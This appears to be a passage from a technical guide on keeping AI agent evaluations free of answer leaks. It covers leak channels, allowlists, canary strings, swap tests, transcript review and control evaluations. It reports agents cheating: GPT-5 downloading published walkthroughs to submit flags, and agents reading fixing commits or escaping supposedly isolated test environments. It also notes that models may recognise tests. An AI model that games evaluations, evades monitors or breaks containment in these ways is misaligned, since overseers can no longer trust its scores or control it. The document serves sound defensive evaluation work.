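| Prompts | Someone who knew the cause wrote the task description | Use the original alarm message |
| Files | A copy of the incident report remains on the test machine | Build the machine from a list of permitted files |
| History | A later commit contains the fix | Delete all later commits |
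| Package managers | A newer version of a library contains the fix | Offer only versions from before the failure |
| Network | The shop's status page explains what went wrong | Disconnect it |
| Search ranking | The document search favors pages that engineers opened after the failure | Rank pages by their words alone |
| Memory | The agent's notes from an earlier attempt contain the verdict | Erase notes between attempts |
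| Other agents | An agent working on the same failure shares its answer | Run each agent separately |
| Feedback | An error message names the faulty part | Return only "right" or "wrong" |
| Simulator | A settings file in the simulated shop names the fault | Keep the settings on another machine |
| Human helpers | An engineer who answers the agent's questions remembers the cause | Use someone who doesn't know it |

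The company can't close the first channel because the model's developer chose the training data. It can still measure that channel by giving the model only the date and the alarm message and asking for the cause. If the model is right more often than guessing would explain, it either remembers the failure or has found a clue in the message. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a program that tests models on data they can't have seen before. The program is starting with models that process images as well as text. The other eleven channels need checking even when the data is new.

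### 3. Close by default and permit by list

The company begins with every channel it controls closed, then opens only those on a written list. A blocklist would leave open any channel nobody thought to name. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends giving agents only the access their task requires. It also recommends a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic, single-use machines, and limits on communication between agents. These measures are meant to prevent agents from causing harm, but they also close several channels in a test.

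Evaluators can decide what network access to permit by reviewing how agents used the network in earlier runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents mostly used it to install software. In hacking challenges, they also consulted documentation and FactorDB, a database of the prime factors of large numbers. CAISI based its current network rules on these observations.

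A permitted address can still give access to too much. The package registries that stayed open in Cursor's sealed runs also carry later versions of the code under repair. The company in the example therefore copies pre-failure versions of the packages needed for each task to its own server, much as forecasting researchers save web pages before an event.

Telling the agent not to look up the answer doesn't close the channel. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inner protections, which rely on the agent's restraint, from outer protections, which are barriers in the test environment. It argues that tests of hacking skill need outer protections because the skill that solves the task can also break the test. The environment then has to be harder to break into than the target, or the agent may find it easier to steal the answers than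 to solve the task.

Clear rules still help. CAISI recommends that evaluators state all the rules they will enforce and no others. When it improved its instructions along these lines, its transcript reviewers also raised fewer false alarms.

### 4. Test the closure

Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Controlling the program's files and messages isn't enough, because it could encode the data in the bill that the owner receives. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program could read the data from changes in speed. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, meaning routes that nobody intended for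 communication.

In an evaluation, the grader and the simulator correspond to the service program, since they need the answer to work. The agent corresponds to the owner, who must not receive it. A grader can signal information to the agent, usually by accident. If the shop test's grader takes longer to reject answers that name the right part of the system, the delay is a covert channel. The company can close it by having the grader reply after a fixed time.

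The company puts a different random marker string in each place the agent shouldn't be able to reach, such as the answer key, the incident report and the grader's own records. It then searches everything that reached the model for those strings. Since each place has its own string, a match also identifies the channel. The company puts one more string in a permitted file to confirm that the search works.

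Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend such strings and would distrust any score from an agent that reproduces one. Searching the agent's input as well as its output also catches an agent that reads a secret without repeating it.

The strings should be meaningless, so that they neither help nor mislead the agent, and long enough to rule out coincidence. Sixteen random letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, allow

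62¹⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁸

possibilities. *AppSci-Bench* shows what can happen with ordinary words. Before any scored run, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scans the files, model calls and event records that an agent could have seen, with a detector deliberately set to flag too much. On seven tasks it produced 348 matches, and people who read them in context found no real leaks. For example, the detector flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented themselves. Such a scan is still worth the reading time because it can find material that the evaluators didn't know was there, while a marker can only reveal access to a place they had thought of.

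A search for the exact string can miss a disguised copy. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) trains fictitious secrets into models and then tries to recover them. It removes punctuation and spaces before comparing text, and it also decodes base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. Neither step would help if a program wrote a summary of the incident report that kept the cause but not the marker.

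**Swapping the secret.** A second test can detect leaks that don't copy any text. It comes from a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, *Security Policies and Security Models*, which gave noninterference its formal definition. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can observe. Let *w* be the full sequence of commands that everyone gives to a system, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. The requirement is

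view(w) = view(purge(w))

for every possible *w*, where "view" means everything the second group observes. In an evaluation, the first group's commands are those with which the evaluators load the answers, and the second group is the agent.

To test this, the company makes two copies of the test for one failure. The answer key and the incident report name the payment database as the cause in copy A and the image server in copy B. Everything the agent is permitted to see is identical. A program then runs the same commands in both copies and compares the outputs. Apart from clock times and other random details, any difference reveals a channel, even if no agent has used it yet. The grader has to be turned off during this comparison because its replies are supposed to depend on the key.

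Next, the agent attempts the task 20 times in each copy, and the company compares the agent's first answer from each attempt, given before the grader replies. Suppose the agent names the image server once in copy A and nine times in copy B. If the copies were equivalent, chance would give copy B a lead at least that large only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the stored answer is probably reaching the agent.

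The swap changes only material that the company controls. An agent that remembers the real cause from the company's blog gives the same answer in both copies, so the test doesn't detect that leak. The company can avoid this problem by adding new, randomly chosen faults to the simulated shop, because nobody has published the answers. The activity records then change too, as they should. Similarly, evaluators could replace the flags in old hacking challenges with new random strings. An agent that submitted an old flag would fail and reveal that it had looked up or remembered the answer, but a published walkthrough could still teach it the method.

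Passing these tests doesn't prove noninterference, because noninterference has to hold for every sequence of commands and the tests try only some of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest also giving a separate agent a budget and telling it to cheat. If it can't break into the environment for, say, $10,000, the evaluators treat the environment as secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. NIST and the two security agencies advise using AI systems for this kind of attack only where stray actions couldn't harm critical systems, so the company should first make sure its simulated shop has no connection to the real one.

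### 5. Compare open and sealed runs on the same items

The comparison between open and sealed runs shows how much a leak matters. It is more precise when both runs use the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Suppose the agent diagnoses 24 of the 40 failures in the open run and 17 in the sealed run. It succeeds on nine failures only in the open run and on two only in the sealed run, so the estimated effect is

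(9 − 2) / 40 = 17.5 points.

If sealing made no difference, each of those 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen about 7 percent of the time. The company should repeat each task several times before it relies on the 17.5-point difference.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar difference on a programming test. A 27-billion-parameter model passed 50.0 percent of sealed runs and 65.0 percent of runs with the network and the repository's history open. Of the 39 successes in 60 open runs, 19 used a leak. If the sealed score also came from 60 runs, the leaks added only nine successes, so the agent would have solved about half of the 19 anyway, as with Cursor's results. With so few runs, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, unless the comparison was task by task.

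In 17 of those open runs, the agent found the fixing commit in the history, and in seven it downloaded code from outside. These add up to 24, so the agent must have done both in about five of the 19 runs. Two channels that carry the same answer can hide each other's effect. If the company closes only the history and the score doesn't change, the agent may have taken the fix from a newer package. Starting with everything closed and opening one channel at a time avoids this mistake.

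### 6. Review transcripts

Reviewers can only find what the transcript contains. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls missing context the most common obstacle. If the transcript of the shop test records that the agent opened a file but not the file's contents, a reviewer can't tell whether the file contained the answer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which uses runs of the Cybench hacking challenges as its example, advises analysts to learn how the task is scored, which tools the agent has and what its prompts contain.

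CAISI reviewed its own Cybench runs this way. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had language models read them first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what each reviewing model received:

- a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone
- the full transcript, including the output of every tool
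- the original score and the intended solution

Each reviewer rated its confidence in each suspicion from 1 to 10, and gave reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the scores of several reviewers and reported cases with an average of at least 5. The first reviewers marked too much as suspicious, such as every internet search, so CAISI used people's corrections to refine the instructions. Giving the reviewers the intended solutions helped considerably, because these challenges hide their flags in many different ways and the reviewers had been mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating.

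This review found that GPT-5 used published solutions three times and o3 did so once. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for the letters that appear in that competition's flags, and submitted the match in its next turn. NIST puts such cases at 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs, which implies roughly 1,100 to 1,600 logs in total if each of the four cases was a single log. The 0.3 percent figure is an average across 11 models, nine of which had no such cases, so the share for GPT-5 alone must be higher.

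A reviewer that looked only for internet searches would have missed another of CAISI's finds, the flag in a configuration file.

People at CAISI checked every successful case in the results. This removes false alarms but doesn't reveal what the models missed, so CAISI calls the 0.3 percent a lower bound. Averaging scores can also hide a leak that only one reviewer notices. For example, scores of 10, 1 and 1 average 4, which is below the threshold. NAAIMES recommends checking automatic reviewers against human judgments on a representative sample. That sample has to include transcripts the reviewers didn't flag.

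CAISI gave its reviewers the score because they had struggled to tell from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, while Cursor's auditor judged runs without the score. Evaluators could review a small sample both ways and compare the results.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) used a simpler method. Its agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code themselves. They could browse the web, but each paper had a list of banned addresses, including those of the authors' own code and any known reproductions. A program searched the logs for those addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They found that 10 of 646 runs had used banned material and set those scores to zero.

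This monitor is cheap and produces few matches to read, but it can't recognize the same code at an address that nobody listed, or in an installed package. CAISI's reviewers can notice a source they were never told about, though they cost more and make less predictable mistakes. Starace and colleagues' correction was small in any case. The best agent's average score was 21.0 percent, so even if all 10 runs had scored that high, setting them to zero would lower the average over all runs by only

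(10 / 646) × 21 ≈ 0.3 points.

A review that finds nothing still leaves room for leaks. If leaks occur at rate *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

One clean run on each of the shop's 40 failures gives a bound of 3/40, or 7.5 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 300 clean runs.

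The bound is higher if the reviewers miss some leaks. If they catch a share *s* of them, it becomes

p ≈ 3 / (s × n).

The judge model in Bridgewater's forecasting study caught 16 of 25 leaks, so its *s* was 0.64. At that *s*, 40 clean runs rule out only leak rates above about 12 percent. The company can estimate *s* by inserting known leaks into copies of its transcripts and counting how many the reviewers find, although real leaks may be harder to spot than planted ones.

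The runs also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of the 40 failures don't count as 400 independent runs, because a file that reveals one answer can do so in all ten attempts. The bound applies only to the tested agent and set-up.

### 7. Report access, leaks and corrected scores

Readers of an evaluation need to know what the agent could access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only from the transcripts the others had published. It now recommends that benchmark designers specify which tools and network access an agent should have.

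The evaluators also have to explain in the report how they corrected the score. Suppose the reviewers had confirmed leaks in two of the 17 successful sealed runs. Counting both as failures gives 15 of 40, or 37.5 percent. Leaving them out gives 15 of 38, or 39.5 percent, but this assumes that the two tasks were typical, and agents may search most on the hardest tasks. The best choice, if feasible, is to close the leak and repeat the two tasks, which gives a result between 37.5 and 42.5 percent.

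If there were no leaks to correct, the company could report that the agent diagnosed 17 of the 40 failures in a sealed run, or 42.5 percent, give or take 15 points. It diagnosed 13 of the 34 failures that the company had never described in public, and 24 of all 40 when every channel was open. None of the markers in closed places reached the agent. The reviewers found no leaks, but they had caught only 18 of 20 planted leaks in a trial, so the leak rate could still be up to about 8 percent.

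Current official guidance supports most of this procedure. CAISI took comments on its draft guideline until the end of March 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft treats internet access as an especially important decision and recommends that evaluators report their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark.

NAAIMES, which builds on that draft, recommends turning off internet access unless it is essential. It also recommends keeping full records, including the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It formally excludes tests of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them. CAISI's list of practices covers closing loopholes and reading transcripts in detail but not marker or swap tests, so evaluators who follow it would have to add those.

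To limit how much published transcripts reveal, CAISI suggests sharing them for only a representative part of the benchmark. It also suggests sharing written solutions only on request.

### When isolation fails

A channel shouldn't count as closed just because the settings list it as closed. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests the company had believed were isolated.

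NIST and the two security agencies advise assuming, when designing controls, that agents will often find configuration mistakes. They also recommend having ways to stop an agent quickly, and checking and strengthening the containment before work resumes. They define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An open connection that no agent used is a similar warning for an evaluator. The score may be valid, but the channel list was wrong, so earlier runs with the same settings need another review.

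### Control evaluations

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards hold against an uncooperative model. The result depends on what the model knows about the safeguards, so evaluators have to state what it knows and check this using the same list of channels. The model may have read published descriptions of a safeguard in training, or it may learn about the safeguard during the test from error messages or another agent's notes.

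In some of these tests, the model should have the information. To test a claim that a safeguard works even against a model that has information about it, evaluators have to supply that information and confirm that the model can use it. Otherwise the safeguard may look stronger than it is, because the model lacked the information or couldn't use it.

Evaluators also need to consider whether the model knows it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may know this without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such remark doesn't show that the model was unaware. A model that recognizes the test might cooperate for that reason alone, and the safeguards would then pass without having been tested against an uncooperative model.
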